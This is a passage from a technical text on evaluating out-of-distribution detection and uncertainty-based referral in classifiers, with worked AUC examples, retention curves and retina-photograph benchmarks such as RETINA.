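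Training on a large, varied set of outliers can greatly improve detection. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, used 50 million small photographs as outliers for CIFAR-10. Outlier exposure raised the AUC of softmax confidence from 0.843 to 0.924 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.877 to 0.976 on house numbers. They had removed the CIFAR images from the collection, but other pictures of CIFAR-10's classes remained. These seem to have harmed a stricter training method, which forced confidence down on every outlier and on all slightly altered copies of it. That method's AUC on CIFAR-100 was 0.700, lower than with no outliers. Applying the strict requirement only to the easiest 80% of outliers raised it to 0.856.

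If a network was trained with outliers, its AUC measures only how well it detects out-of-distribution inputs after seeing those particular outliers. Comparing such a method with others is fair if they used the same outliers and the test datasets do not resemble those outliers.

### Counting pairs

Suppose a test has five OOD inputs (O) and five ID inputs (I), and sorting them from the most to the least uncertain gives

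O O O I O I I O I I.

There are 5 × 5 = 25 ways to pair an OOD input with an ID input. A pair is in the right order if the OOD input has the higher uncertainty score, so we can count the correctly ordered pairs by adding up the number of I's to the right of each O. The last two columns of the table show the shares of OOD and ID inputs flagged when the threshold falls just below each input.

| Position | Input | ID inputs ranked below it | OOD inputs flagged | ID inputs flagged |
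|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | O | 5 | 20% | 0% |
| 2 | O | 5 | 40% | 0% |
| 3 | O | 5 | 60% | 0% |
| 4 | I | | 60% | 20% |
| 5 | O | 4 | 80% | 20% |
| 6 | I | | 80% | 40% |
| 7 | I | | 80% | 60% |
| 8 | O | 2 | 100% | 60% |
| 9 | I | | 100% | 80% |
| 10 | I | | 100% | 100% |

The counts add up to 5 + 5 + 5 + 4 + 2 = 21, so the detection AUC is 21/25 = 0.84.

Two sets of 10,000 images form 100 million pairs, but sorting the images by uncertainty avoids checking each pair. Ranking the ten inputs in our example from 1 for the least uncertain to 10 for the most gives the OOD inputs ranks 10, 9, 8, 6 and 3, which add up to 36. The lowest possible sum for five inputs is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15. The difference, 21, is the number of correctly ordered pairs, known as the Mann–Whitney U statistic. Galil and colleagues also relate the AUC to an older measure from psychology, the gamma correlation, which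 equals 2 × AUC − 1. Here it is 0.68, the 21 correctly ordered pairs minus the 4 wrongly ordered ones, divided by 25.

The AUC is computed over pairs of one in-distribution and one out-of-distribution input, so setting some inputs aside changes what it measures. When two scores are tested on the same images, the sampling errors in their AUCs are correlated, and a significance test comparing them has to account for this.

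### Ties

The usual rule counts a tied pair as half right:

AUC = P(OOD score > ID score) + ½ P(OOD score = ID score).

If the inputs in positions 4 and 5 had the same score, a wrong pair would count as half right and the AUC would rise to 21.5/25 = 0.86. If the inputs in positions 3 and 4 tied instead, a right pair would count as half right and the AUC would fall to 0.82. Breaking ties at random would also give half credit on average. Breaking them by the inputs' order in the file is a mistake, because a score that is the same for every input could get an AUC of 1 if the OOD inputs come first.

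In their 2020 paper, Bitterwolf and colleagues object that giving ties half credit assigns a constant score an AUC of 0.5, although it distinguishes nothing. They define a conservative AUC that gives ties no credit, so the constant score gets 0. They had seen networks whose confidences tied because of rounding, although the two versions agreed for every result in their paper. A drawback of the conservative version is that reversing a score no longer turns an AUC of A into 1 − A when there are ties. Reporting the usual AUC with the share of tied pairs also warns readers about ties.

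### The ROC curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the same count graphically. It plots the detection rate (the share of OOD inputs flagged) on the vertical axis against the false alarm rate (the share of ID inputs flagged) on the horizontal axis. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the system flags nothing. As the threshold falls past the ten inputs, each O moves the curve up by 0.2 and each I moves it right by 0.2.

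The area under the curve consists of five strips, one for each I, each 0.2 wide. Their heights are the detection rates at those steps: 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 1 and 1. The total area is 0.2 × 4.2 = 0.84. This matches the earlier value because each strip's height is the share of OOD inputs ranked above that ID input. A tie between an O and an I moves the curve up and right at once. The resulting diagonal leaves half of a small rectangle under the curve, which gives the tie its half credit.

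Only the order of the scores affects the curve. Bitterwolf and colleagues (2022) prove that two scores have the same AUC on every pair of ID and OOD distributions if and only if one is a strictly increasing function of the other. Such scores also have the same miss rate at any fixed false alarm rate. A good AUC therefore does not mean that the score values are sensible. In the 2020 experiments, a digit classifier trained with outlier exposure had an AUC of 0.927 for detecting handwritten letters, even though its average confidence on the letters was 87.9%.

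### When OOD inputs are rare

The AUC compares one OOD input with one ID input at a time, so it does not depend on how common OOD inputs are, but the usefulness of a flag does. Suppose a detector flags 95% of OOD inputs and 5% of ID inputs. Its precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD.

| Per million inputs | 1 in 2 is OOD | 1 in 1,000 is OOD |
|---|---|---|
| OOD inputs flagged | 475,000 | 950 |
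| ID inputs flagged | 25,000 | 49,950 |
| Precision | 95% | 1.9% |

In the second case, a person reviewing the flags would find about one OOD input in every 54 flagged. Raising the precision to 50% without losing any detections would require cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to below 0.1%. The AUC cannot show whether a detector could do that, because thresholds this strict account for only a thin strip of the area under the ROC curve, at its left edge.

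Some papers report the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the detection rate. One common way to compute it is to average the precision at each OOD input in the ranking. For the ten inputs this gives (1 + 1 + 1 + 4/5 + 5/8)/5 = 0.885. Replacing each ID input with ten copies, so that OOD inputs are 1 in 11, leaves the AUC at 0.84 but lowers the precision-recall area to 0.686. This dependence on the share of OOD inputs is useful only if the test has the same share as real use, and in most tests the share comes from the sizes of the datasets. Treating ID inputs as the ones to find gives a different area, 0.853 for the original ten, so papers need to specify which inputs they treat as the ones to find.

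Detection accuracy, the share of all inputs that the system classifies correctly, also depends on the proportion of inputs that are OOD. When 1 in 1,000 inputs is OOD, a system that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate.

### False positives at 95%

The most common measure at a single threshold is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, or FPR95. Its meaning depends on which group counts as positive:

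- With ID as positive, FPR95 is the miss rate used above, with at least 95% of ID inputs left unflagged.
- With OOD as positive, the threshold flags at least 95% of OOD inputs, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that it flags as well.

With five inputs in each group, "at least 95%" means all five. If all five ID inputs must stay unflagged, the threshold goes after position 3 and misses two of the five OOD inputs, so FPR95 is 40%. If all five OOD inputs must be flagged, the threshold goes after position 8 and flags three of the five ID inputs, so FPR95 is 60%.

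*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) reports that papers differ in whether they treat ID or OOD as the positive class. The OpenOOD benchmark used ID and the paper that introduced ViM used OOD, so their FPR95 figures measure different things. Some papers did not specify their choice.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also object that researchers often set a new threshold for each OOD dataset, whereas a deployed system has only one. This objection applies when OOD is the positive class, because the threshold then depends on the OOD inputs. Treating ID as positive allows the same threshold to be used for every OOD dataset, which is a good reason to prefer it.

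### Measuring room for error in the threshold

A detector can have a perfect AUC even if its highest ID score is 0.500 and its lowest OOD score is 0.501. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that such a detector is fragile because a slightly misplaced threshold would ruin it. Their alternative, the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), requires scores between 0 and 1. It is the average of the areas under two curves, the false alarm rate and the miss rate, each plotted against the threshold. An AUTC of 0 is perfect, and random scores get 0.5.

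The two areas have a simple meaning. The area under the false alarm curve is the average ID score, and the area under the miss curve is 1 minus the average OOD score. So

AUTC = ½ (1 + average ID score − average OOD score).

AUTC therefore depends on the scale of the scores. If every ID input scores 0.5 and every OOD input scores 0.6, the AUTC is 0.45. Stretching the interval from 0.5 to 0.6 to fill the range from 0 to 1 lowers the AUTC to 0, although thresholding the stretched scores can produce only the same decisions as before. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list this sensitivity among the measure's limitations. It is a serious limitation when comparing methods whose scores have no natural scale, such as energy or Mahalanobis distance.

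In their own results, AUC and AUTC rank two detectors differently. They compared ODIN with SNGP, a network with distance-preserving features and an output layer based on a Gaussian process, both trained on CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, ODIN had the higher AUC (0.991 against 0.974) and missed fewer OOD images at a 5% false-alarm rate (4.3% against 14.1%). But SNGP had the better AUTC (0.264 against 0.336, where lower is better), largely because its ID scores averaged 0.03 and ODIN's averaged 0.45.

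### Setting a threshold from ID data

A threshold can be set without any OOD examples. The system computes scores for ID validation inputs that played no part in training and places the threshold at the 95% quantile, the value that 95% of these scores do not exceed. With 1,000 validation inputs, it can flag every new input that scores higher than the 951st smallest validation score.

If a new input comes from the same distribution as the validation inputs, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 1,001 positions among the validation scores. Only 50 of these positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 50/1,001, just under 5%. That figure is an average over possible validation sets. For a particular set of 1,000, the true rate will usually be between about 3.7% and 6.4%, and with 100 validation inputs the range is several times wider.

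The guarantee covers all ID inputs together, so every member of a class that makes up 2% of them could be flagged while the overall rate stayed at 5%. The guarantee also no longer holds if ordinary inputs change, for instance when a clinic buys a new camera.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues set one threshold for each detector so that it flagged 5% of CIFAR-10 images, then applied that threshold to three OOD datasets. This procedure doesn't limit how many OOD inputs a detector misses.

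| OOD dataset | ODIN: AUC | ODIN: missed | SNGP: AUC | SNGP: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.991 | 4.3% | 0.974 | 14.1% |
| LSUN (photographs of scenes) | 0.979 | 11.4% | 0.991 | 5.0% |
| House numbers | 0.899 | 50.9% | 0.991 | 5.0% |

ODIN's AUC of 0.899 for house numbers sounds respectable, but at this threshold the detector missed half of them.

A separate OOD dataset, kept out of the final test, can guide the choice of a different balance between false alarms and misses. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also used CIFAR-100 as the OOD data to find the threshold at which the two errors were equally common. With that threshold, ODIN missed only 17.0% of house numbers, but its false alarm rate rose from 5% to 19.6%. CIFAR-100 is harder to tell from CIFAR-10 than the other three datasets are, which lowered the threshold. An easy validation set would have raised it and left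 more OOD images undetected.

### What is provable without OOD examples

Fang and colleagues study when a method can be guaranteed to learn a good detector from ID data alone. They call OOD detection learnable under AUC if some training procedure approaches the best AUC possible within its family of scores as the amount of ID data grows. The procedure must do this for every combination of ID and OOD distributions under consideration, and a single bound on the shortfall must hold for all of them. The proportion of OOD inputs doesn't matter because it does not affect the AUC.

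If every combination of ID and OOD distributions is allowed, detection is not learnable for any family in which two scores rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders, which includes every useful family. For example, suppose ID inputs are a or b with equal probability, and OOD inputs are either always a or always b. If they are always a, the best score ranks a as more suspicious and has an AUC of 0.75, since half of the ID-OOD pairs are ranked correctly and half are tied. If they are always b, the opposite ranking is best and also has an AUC of 0.75. The ID data is identical in both cases, so it can't be used to choose between the rankings, and the wrong one has an AUC of 0.25.

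Fang and colleagues turn this into a general requirement. For a fixed score, the AUC on a mixture of two OOD sources is always the weighted average of the separate AUCs. Learnability requires the best achievable AUCs to average in the same way. In the example, the two best values average 0.75, but no score exceeds 0.5 on an equal mixture of a and b.

The example relies on overlap, meaning that the same input can be ID or OOD. Even without overlap, detection is not learnable in general. The second impossibility theorem uses the VC dimension, d, which here is the largest number of pairs of inputs that a family of scores can order in every possible combination. Detection is not learnable if d is finite, for every input some score in the family ranks it as the most suspicious, and there are at least (28d + 14) log(14d + 7) possible inputs. For d = 10, that is only about 1,500 inputs. Standard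 neural networks have a finite VC dimension.

Fang and colleagues also prove positive results under narrower conditions. If ID and OOD inputs don't overlap and the number of possible inputs is finite, detection is learnable exactly when the family contains a perfect score for every combination, and a large enough network provides one. The number of possible digital images is finite, but it is 256³⁰⁷² for colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels, so we can conclude little from this about training sets of realistic size. Another result assumes that an equal mixture of ID and OOD inputs covers the whole range of possible inputs fairly evenly, so any part of the range without ID data must be OOD. Detection is then learnable if the family also has a finite VC dimension, includes constant scores and contains a perfect score for each case.

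The results are more encouraging for far-OOD inputs, which Fang and colleagues define as lying at least a minimum distance from every ID input. They conclude that detection is learnable in this case with a suitable family of scores, and that a kNN detector approaches the best possible performance if the inputs are confined to a bounded region and the classification task is itself learnable. With enough training data, nearly every ID input has a training example closer than the minimum distance, and no OOD input does. Feature collapse can remove that gap for a detector that measures distance between features.

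Fang and colleagues leave open whether near-OOD detection is feasible. In some near-OOD tasks, the in-distribution and OOD data overlap, so their impossibility results can apply. When handwritten letters are tested against digits, for example, even a person cannot always tell an "l" from a 1.

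## Drawing the curve as data is retained

The detection AUC does not depend on what happens after the system flags an input. In practice, a person usually takes over the flagged inputs, and a retention curve shows how good the network's answers to the rest are as the number of flagged inputs grows. The procedure has six steps:

1. Assemble a test set with known correct answers and run the network on it once, recording its answer and uncertainty score for each input.
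2. Sort the inputs from most to least uncertain.
3. Set aside the most uncertain input, or the most uncertain 1% if the test set is large.
4. Measure performance on the inputs that remain.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, setting aside more each time, until only a few inputs remain.
6. Plot each result against the retention fraction.

Removing inputs shrinks the set of answers being evaluated but doesn't change the network's answers. Inputs with equal scores should be removed together, because any order among them would be arbitrary.

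### A curve for ten inputs

This example reuses the ranking from the AUC calculation, O O O I O I I O I I, with the most uncertain input first. In it, every O belongs to a class the network never learned, so the network must misclassify it, and the network classifies every I correctly. The last three columns give the share of errors among the kept inputs for the score that produced this ranking, an ideal score and a random score.

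| Set aside | Kept | Errors kept | This score | Ideal score | Random score (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 9 | 4 | 44% | 44% | 50% |
| 2 | 8 | 3 | 38% | 38% | 50% |
| 3 | 7 | 2 | 29% | 29% | 50% |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 33% | 17% | 50% |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 33% | 0% | 50% |
| 8 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

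The error share falls from 5/10 to 2/7 after 3 inputs are removed, to 1/5 after 5, and to 0/2 after 8. It also rises at some steps. For example, removing the correct answer in position 4 raises it from 2/7 to 2/6, because fewer inputs remain but the number of errors is the same.

An ideal score sets aside all the errors first, so its curve reaches zero when the share set aside equals the network's error rate, here 50%. A random score sets aside right and wrong answers in proportion on average, so its average curve is flat. Any single random ordering varies around that line, most of all where few inputs remain. A random ordering of these ten inputs would also end with two correct answers 22% of the time, so the 0/2 is weak evidence by itself.

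An uncertainty score can do worse than random if it assigns the lowest uncertainty to the model's mistakes. For example, reversing the ten-input ranking and setting aside the five inputs now ranked most uncertain leaves four errors among the other five. Band and colleagues nevertheless describe random uncertainty as the worst possible, and *Shifts* (Malinin, Gal and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of weather, translation and driving data, treats the random and ideal curves as bounds.

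### Which inputs to pool

If the test set contained only the five ID inputs, the curve would be flat at zero, because the network classifies them all correctly. It would be flat at 100% with only the five OOD inputs, whatever the score. Therefore, under semantic shift, a retention curve reflects detection only if the test set contains both groups. Under covariate shift, a curve for the shifted inputs alone is useful, because the network can get some of them right.

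The curve also depends on the ratio of ID to OOD inputs. With ten copies of each ID input, the detection AUC is still 0.84, but the curve starts at an error share of 5/55, or 9%, instead of 50%.

In real datasets, the larger group can outweigh the smaller one. Band and colleagues had 10,906 American validation photographs and only 733 Indian ones. For one curve, they balanced the groups by using every Indian photograph 14 times and drawing another 644 at random. A balanced curve is sensitive to both groups, but it predicts performance in use only if half the inputs will be shifted.

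Malinin and colleagues pool in-distribution and shifted inputs because separating them would not separate easy inputs from hard ones. A network may be accurate and justifiably certain on some shifted inputs, and it may do badly on rare inputs that match its training data. Their weather test has 561,105 records from the same climates and months as the training data and 576,626 from snowy and polar climates later in the year, so it is close to balanced without any copying. *Shifts 2.0* (Malinin, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2022) keeps the pooled design for brain scans and cargo ships, and adds that in real use nobody knows in advance whether or how an input has shifted.

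### What counts as an error

Counting every OOD input as an error makes sense when none of the available labels fits. Under covariate shift the labels still apply, so the experimenter compares each prediction with the true label, and a correctly classified retina photograph from India counts as a success.

The curve also counts the network's mistakes on ID inputs, so it measures more than detection performance. Suppose the network misclassifies the ID input in position 10, the one it is most certain about. The detection AUC is still 0.84, but the error share now goes from 6/10 to 3/7, 2/5 and 1/2 after 3, 5 and 8 inputs are removed, and reaches 1/1 when only that input remains.

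Errors can also vary in size. One of the weather tasks is to predict air temperature, so the vertical axis can show the average squared error on the retained forecasts.

### Dropping inputs or giving them to an expert

The ten-input table drops whatever the score sets aside. Malinin and colleagues instead replace each set-aside prediction with the correct answer, as if a perfect expert had supplied it, and measure the error over the whole test set. If r is the retention fraction and e(r) is the error share among the kept inputs, then

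error over all inputs = r × e(r).

For the ten inputs, this gives an error rate of 0.5 with everything kept, then 0.2, 0.1 and 0 with 7, 5 and 2 kept. The curve can never rise as more inputs go to the expert, because each replacement either removes an error or changes nothing. The random baseline also changes, to a straight line from 0.5 down to 0, because some errors go to the expert even when the score is useless. A falling curve is therefore evidence of a good score only if it falls below that line.

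Someone who relies on the network's own answers needs e(r), the error on the retained inputs. A hospital measuring the combined mistakes of its network and doctors needs the error over all inputs, and should also count the doctors' mistakes. If the doctors are wrong in a share q of the cases they receive, the total error is r × e(r) + (1 − r) × q. With q at 10%, passing eight of the ten inputs to the doctors gives a total error of 0.08 rather than 0.

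Malinin and colleagues found that when most errors are about the same size, their curve can depend more on the network's overall accuracy than on the quality of its uncertainty. They therefore add a second, the F1-retention curve. To draw it, they first label each prediction acceptable or not, for example by whether a temperature forecast is within one degree. They then plot the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of kept predictions that are acceptable) and recall (the share of acceptable predictions that the system keeps).

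F1 is 0.67 with all ten inputs kept, 0.83 with seven, 0.80 with five and 0.57 with two. Unlike the error share, F1 gets worse when the system sets aside many good answers to avoid a few bad ones.

### Where the curves came from

The idea of letting a classifier decline to answer long predates deep learning. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, traces it to work by Chow in 1970. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) credits Chow with the first rule for the best trade-off between errors and rejections. In its simplest form, the rule assigns a loss of 1 to an error and d to a rejection, and rejects an input when the probability that the best answer is wrong exceeds d. According to *Learning with Rejection*, El-Yaniv and Wiener later studied the trade-off between coverage and accuracy. Maganti credits Geifman and El-Yaniv with formalising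 risk-coverage curves for deep classifiers in 2017. Risk in these curves is the average loss on the kept inputs, which equals the share of errors when every mistake counts equally.

Biologists arrived at a similar plot while comparing classifiers for data from microarrays, which measure the activity of many genes at once. In *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009) objected that earlier comparisons had made each classifier label every sample, however uncertain the prediction. *Stacked Confusion Reject Plots (SCORE)* (2024) reports that accuracy-rejection curves are still widely used.

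Accuracy can be a poor choice for the vertical axis when one class is rare. In the EyePACS test photographs, 19.2% show sight-threatening disease, so a network that labels every photograph "healthy" is 80.8% accurate. *Precision and Recall Reject Curves for Classification* (2023) proposes plotting precision or recall instead. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* notes that classifiers that learn when to reject during training may need retraining for every rejection rate, so getting enough points for a curve takes a lot of computation.

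Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, applied this plot to retina photographs. They used Monte Carlo dropout, scored each photograph by the spread of its predicted disease probabilities, and plotted accuracy and task AUC against the share of photographs retained. As a control, they set aside the same number of photographs at random. For moderate or worse disease, the task AUC rose from 0.927 with all photographs to 0.956 with 70% retained.

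They also scored photographs by the entropy of a single run with dropout switched off. For detecting mild disease, this did worse than random referral until they had referred about 30% of the photographs, and they concluded that Bayesian methods were necessary. The comparison is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because it used the task AUC, which can fall on the retained inputs even while referral removes errors.

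*A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (Filos, Farquhar and colleagues, 2019) turned the procedure into a public benchmark. Its comparison of Monte Carlo dropout with an ordinary network is unusually well controlled because both used the same trained weights. They differed only during testing, when Monte Carlo dropout kept dropout on and averaged predictions over 100 runs. The table shows accuracy on the American photographs.

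| Method | 100% kept | 70% kept | 50% kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 84.5% | 87.1% | 91.3% |
| Same network, dropout off | 84.2% | 84.9% | 86.1% |
| Random referral | 84.2% | 84.3% | 84.8% |

The methods have almost the same accuracy when all the data is retained, so the gap at 50% retention comes nearly entirely from how well each score finds the errors. With dropout off, the network did only slightly better than random referral. Filos and colleagues tested the Indian photographs separately, and Monte Carlo dropout's accuracy on them rose from 78.6% to 84.1% when half were retained. These networks are small by later standards, with about 2.5 million weights.

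Maganti applies the procedure to individual pixels, using networks that trace blood vessels in retina photographs. Maganti combined the predictions for six flipped or rotated copies of each photograph, set a separate threshold for each photograph, and deferred 25% of pixels. This cut the error rate among the accepted pixels to about 80% below the original rate. Maganti describes this as removing 80% of the errors, but the deferred pixels contained about 85% of them, because the accepted pixels were three quarters of the total and had about a fifth of the original error rate.

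The same procedure therefore appears under several names, with small differences in the axes.

| Curve | Horizontal axis | Vertical axis | Inputs set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-coverage curve | Share kept | Average loss on kept inputs | Dropped |
| Accuracy-rejection curve | Share kept or share set aside | Accuracy on kept inputs | Dropped |
| Retained-data curve (Leibig and colleagues, Filos and colleagues) | Share kept | Accuracy or task AUC on kept inputs | Dropped |
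| Referral curve (Band and colleagues) | Share set aside | Accuracy or task AUC on kept inputs | Dropped |
| Error-retention curve (Malinin and colleagues) | Share kept | Average error over all inputs | Replaced with correct answers |

With a good score, accuracy rises from left to right if the horizontal axis shows the share of data set aside, and falls if it shows the share kept.

### The RETINA benchmark

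The RETINA benchmark by Band and colleagues extends the 2019 benchmark with larger networks (ResNet-50), more methods and a second kind of shift. The test on Indian photographs is its country shift. For the severity shift, Band and colleagues trained the networks on 33,545 photographs of eyes with at most moderate disease, then tested them on another 40,727 such photographs and on 3,524 of eyes with severe or proliferative disease, the two most advanced grades. This split imitates a real shortage, since photographs of advanced disease are harder to collect.

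They compared six ways of training a network, and also ensembles of three networks trained in each way. Besides the plain network and Monte Carlo dropout, four methods fit an approximate posterior:

- Mean-field variational inference gives every weight its own normal distribution.
- A radial version changes how it draws the weights from those distributions.
- A function-space version fits the distribution by comparing the network's outputs rather than its weights.
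- A rank-1 version saves computation by varying only two vectors for each weight matrix.

The uncertainty score is the predictive entropy of the averaged output. Band and colleagues chose it because it reflects both data and model uncertainty, and either can lead to a wrong diagnosis.

### A curve that behaves

Accuracy on the severe cases rose steadily as the networks referred more photographs. The table gives averages over repeated training runs. Its last column shows the detection AUC for telling severe cases from milder ones.

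| Method | No referral | 50% referred | 70% referred | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 86.4% | 99.5% | 100.0% | 34.9% |
| Plain network | 74.4% | 93.2% | 98.6% | 44.0% |
| Deep ensemble | 74.5% | 89.8% | 97.0% | 56.8% |
| Mean-field | 71.5% | 86.7% | 94.1% | 51.3% |
| Radial ensemble | 54.4% | 58.0% | 60.6% | 79.7% |

Band and colleagues report that Monte Carlo dropout reached 100% near 50% referral, while the plain network needed nearly 20 percentage points more referral to reach it. Monte Carlo dropout led partly because it made fewer mistakes before referral and partly because it ranked its mistakes better. The plain network misclassified about 900 of the 3,524 photographs, and about 120 of those errors remained in the half it kept, so referral caught roughly 87% of its errors. Monte Carlo dropout misclassified about 480, and about 9 remained, so referral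 caught 98%.

Neither Monte Carlo dropout nor the plain network came close to the ideal curve. With perfect ranking, Monte Carlo dropout would have reached 100% after referring 13.6% of the photographs, and the plain network after referring 25.6%.

Detection AUC ranks the methods in almost the opposite order to accuracy. Monte Carlo dropout had the best curve among the single networks but usually gave lower uncertainty to a severe case than to a milder one, probably because severe disease shows the familiar signs more strongly. The radial ensemble was the best detector of severe cases, but its uncertainty barely distinguished those it got wrong from those it got right. Leibig and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 2017. Their uncertainty score worked well for referral but did not clearly separate the American retina photographs from ImageNet pictures of everyday things.

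Every severe case is diseased, so accuracy on this test is the share of diseased eyes that the network recognises. This makes high accuracy easier to reach, because a network that called every photograph diseased would score 100% at every referral rate. Monte Carlo dropout was not doing that, since its accuracy on the milder photographs, most of which were healthy, rose from 90.5% to 97.2% at 50% referral.

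The severity-shift curves are also not typical of covariate shift. On the Indian photographs, most methods' task AUC fell as they referred more images.

### Reading off a referral rate

Band and colleagues explain that a clinic can use a rising curve in two ways. It can start from an accuracy target and find the lowest referral rate that meets it. To reach 95% accuracy on severe cases, the plain network would need to refer between 50% and 70% of cases, and Monte Carlo dropout fewer than 50%. Or the clinic can start from the number of patients its doctors have time to see. On Leibig and colleagues' curve for mild or worse disease, a clinic able to refer 20% of photographs would get at least 90% accuracy on the rest, compared with about 87% if it referred photographs at random.

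If the curve rises throughout, the clinic should refer as many patients as its doctors can see. If it dips, the best number to refer depends on whether the clinic wants to minimize the error rate among the remaining inputs or the total number of errors. In the ten-input example, setting aside seven inputs gives a higher error rate among the rest (1/3) than setting aside five (1/5). But both leave the same single error, so a clinic with reliable doctors would make no more errors overall by referring seven.

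The clinic must also use the curve for the mix of patients it expects. The 99.5% for Monte Carlo dropout applies if the clinic refers the most uncertain half of the severe cases. A real clinic does not know which cases are severe, so it would refer the most uncertain half of all its patients. The network is usually more certain about severe cases, so the clinic would probably refer fewer than half of them and miss more of the network's mistakes on them.

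Some mistakes have too little uncertainty to be referred at any practical referral rate. Band and colleagues plotted the uncertainty of right and wrong answers separately and found that the plain, mean-field and rank-1 networks had misdiagnosed many severe cases with low uncertainty. In these cases, the network classifies a diseased eye as healthy and the image is never referred to a doctor.

Patients arrive one at a time, so the clinic cannot rank them all by uncertainty before choosing whom to refer. It has to set a threshold in advance, using the uncertainty score at the chosen referral rate on a curve drawn from validation photographs. If a new camera makes the network less certain overall, a threshold meant to refer 20% of patients might refer 40%. If the camera makes the network wrongly certain, the referral rate will fall and the number of mistakes will rise.

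## Why AUC can mislead on retained data

Many retention curves show AUC instead of accuracy or error. Filos and colleagues expected both accuracy and AUC to improve as a network referred more of its uncertain cases. AUC often does improve. In *Quantifying and Leveraging Predictive Uncertainty for Medical Image Assessment* (2020), a network that distinguishes right from left kidneys in ultrasound images had an AUC of 0.972 on all the images and 0.991 on the 80% with the lowest uncertainty.

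A retained-set AUC, meaning any AUC recomputed on only the kept inputs, can fall even while the uncertainty score is removing the right inputs. The detection AUC can fall because the same score is used to choose which inputs to keep and then to rank them. For the task AUC, the reason is that a classifier can mislabel an input and still rank it correctly against the other class.

### Detection AUC on the inputs that remain

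The ten-input ranking used in earlier examples, O O O I O I I O I I, has a detection AUC of 0.84. The table gives the AUC after removing the three, five or eight most uncertain inputs.

| Set aside | Inputs left, most uncertain first | OOD share | Pairs in the right order | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | O O O I O I I O I I | 50% | 21 of 25 | 0.84 |
| 3 | I O I I O I I | 29% | 6 of 10 | 0.60 |
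| 5 | I I O I I | 20% | 2 of 4 | 0.50 |
| 8 | I I | 0% | No pairs | Undefined |

The filter is working, since its first five removals include four of the five OOD inputs, yet the AUC on the retained data is then the same as for random guessing. After eight removals, the filter has removed every OOD input, but the AUC is undefined because no OOD inputs remain to compare with the in-distribution ones.

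The AUC falls because the OOD inputs that are easiest to detect are removed first. The first three each ranked above all five ID inputs, so removing them eliminates 15 correctly ordered pairs but leaves all four wrongly ordered pairs.

The same thing happens with any ranking without ties. The next input removed always has the highest remaining score. If it is OOD, every pair it belongs to is in the right order, so removing it can't raise the AUC of the retained set. If it is ID, every pair it belongs to is in the wrong order, so removing it can't lower the AUC. A measure of filtering should instead rise after a correct flag and fall after a false alarm. In the example, removing the ID input in fourth place raises the AUC from 0.60 to 0.75. After seven removals only O I I is left and the AUC is 1, although the OOD share has gone back up to a third.

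The ROC curve shows how much the AUC will fall. Let a be the share of OOD inputs flagged so far and b the share of ID inputs flagged. Then

retained-set AUC = (area under the ROC curve, above height a and to the right of b) / [(1 − a)(1 − b)].

Flagging inputs cuts a strip off the bottom of the ROC plot and another off the left side, and the formula rescales the rest to a full square. A good score's curve climbs steeply at the left, and the cut removes that steep part. After three removals in the example, a is 0.6, b is 0, and the remaining area is 0.24, so the formula gives 0.24/0.4 = 0.60 again.

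AUC can fall on retained data even when the score is useful, and a larger test set doesn't prevent this. Suppose scores are normally distributed with variance 1, with mean 0 for ID inputs and 2 for OOD inputs. The AUC on all the data is 0.92. A threshold that flags 5% of the ID inputs also flags 64% of the OOD inputs, which is decent filtering, but the AUC on the retained inputs is only about 0.85. A score that ranked inputs at random would have an average AUC of 0.5 at every retention level, so its AUC would look steadier than that of a score that works.

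Statisticians call this effect range restriction. Entrance exam scores usually predict grades less well among admitted students than they would among all applicants, because admission removes most of the applicants with low scores.

AUC recomputed on the retained data estimates how well the score would separate out-of-distribution inputs from the rest if the system had to flag more of the remaining inputs. It is also a reasonable way to test a second, different detector on the inputs the first one retained. But it does not measure how well the first detector filtered the data.

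The failure AUC has the same flaw because it also ranks inputs by the uncertainty score. In the ten-input example, the model gets every OOD input wrong and every other input right, so the failure AUC equals the detection AUC at every step.

### Wrong label, good rank

The task AUC is calculated by ranking cases by the classifier's predicted probability of the positive class, not by the uncertainty score. With two classes, however, softmax confidence, functional margin and entropy all depend only on how far that probability is from 0.5, so all three remove the cases nearest 0.5.

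Take 100 cases, ten of them positive, and a classifier that answers "positive" above 0.5.

| Classifier's output | Positives | Negatives | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 0 | Positive |
| 0.45 | 5 | 0 | Negative |
| 0.4 | 0 | 20 | Negative |
| 0.1 | 0 | 70 | Negative |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0 | Negative |

The classifier gets six of the ten positives wrong and all 90 negatives right, so its accuracy is 94%. Nine of the positives rank above every negative and the tenth ranks below them all, so the task AUC is 810/900 = 0.90.

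Removing the 25 cases nearest 0.5 (the five positives at 0.45 and the 20 negatives at 0.4) eliminates five of the six errors and raises accuracy on the remaining 75 cases to 98.7%. But the AUC falls to 0.80, because four of the five remaining positives outrank all 70 negatives and the fifth outranks none.

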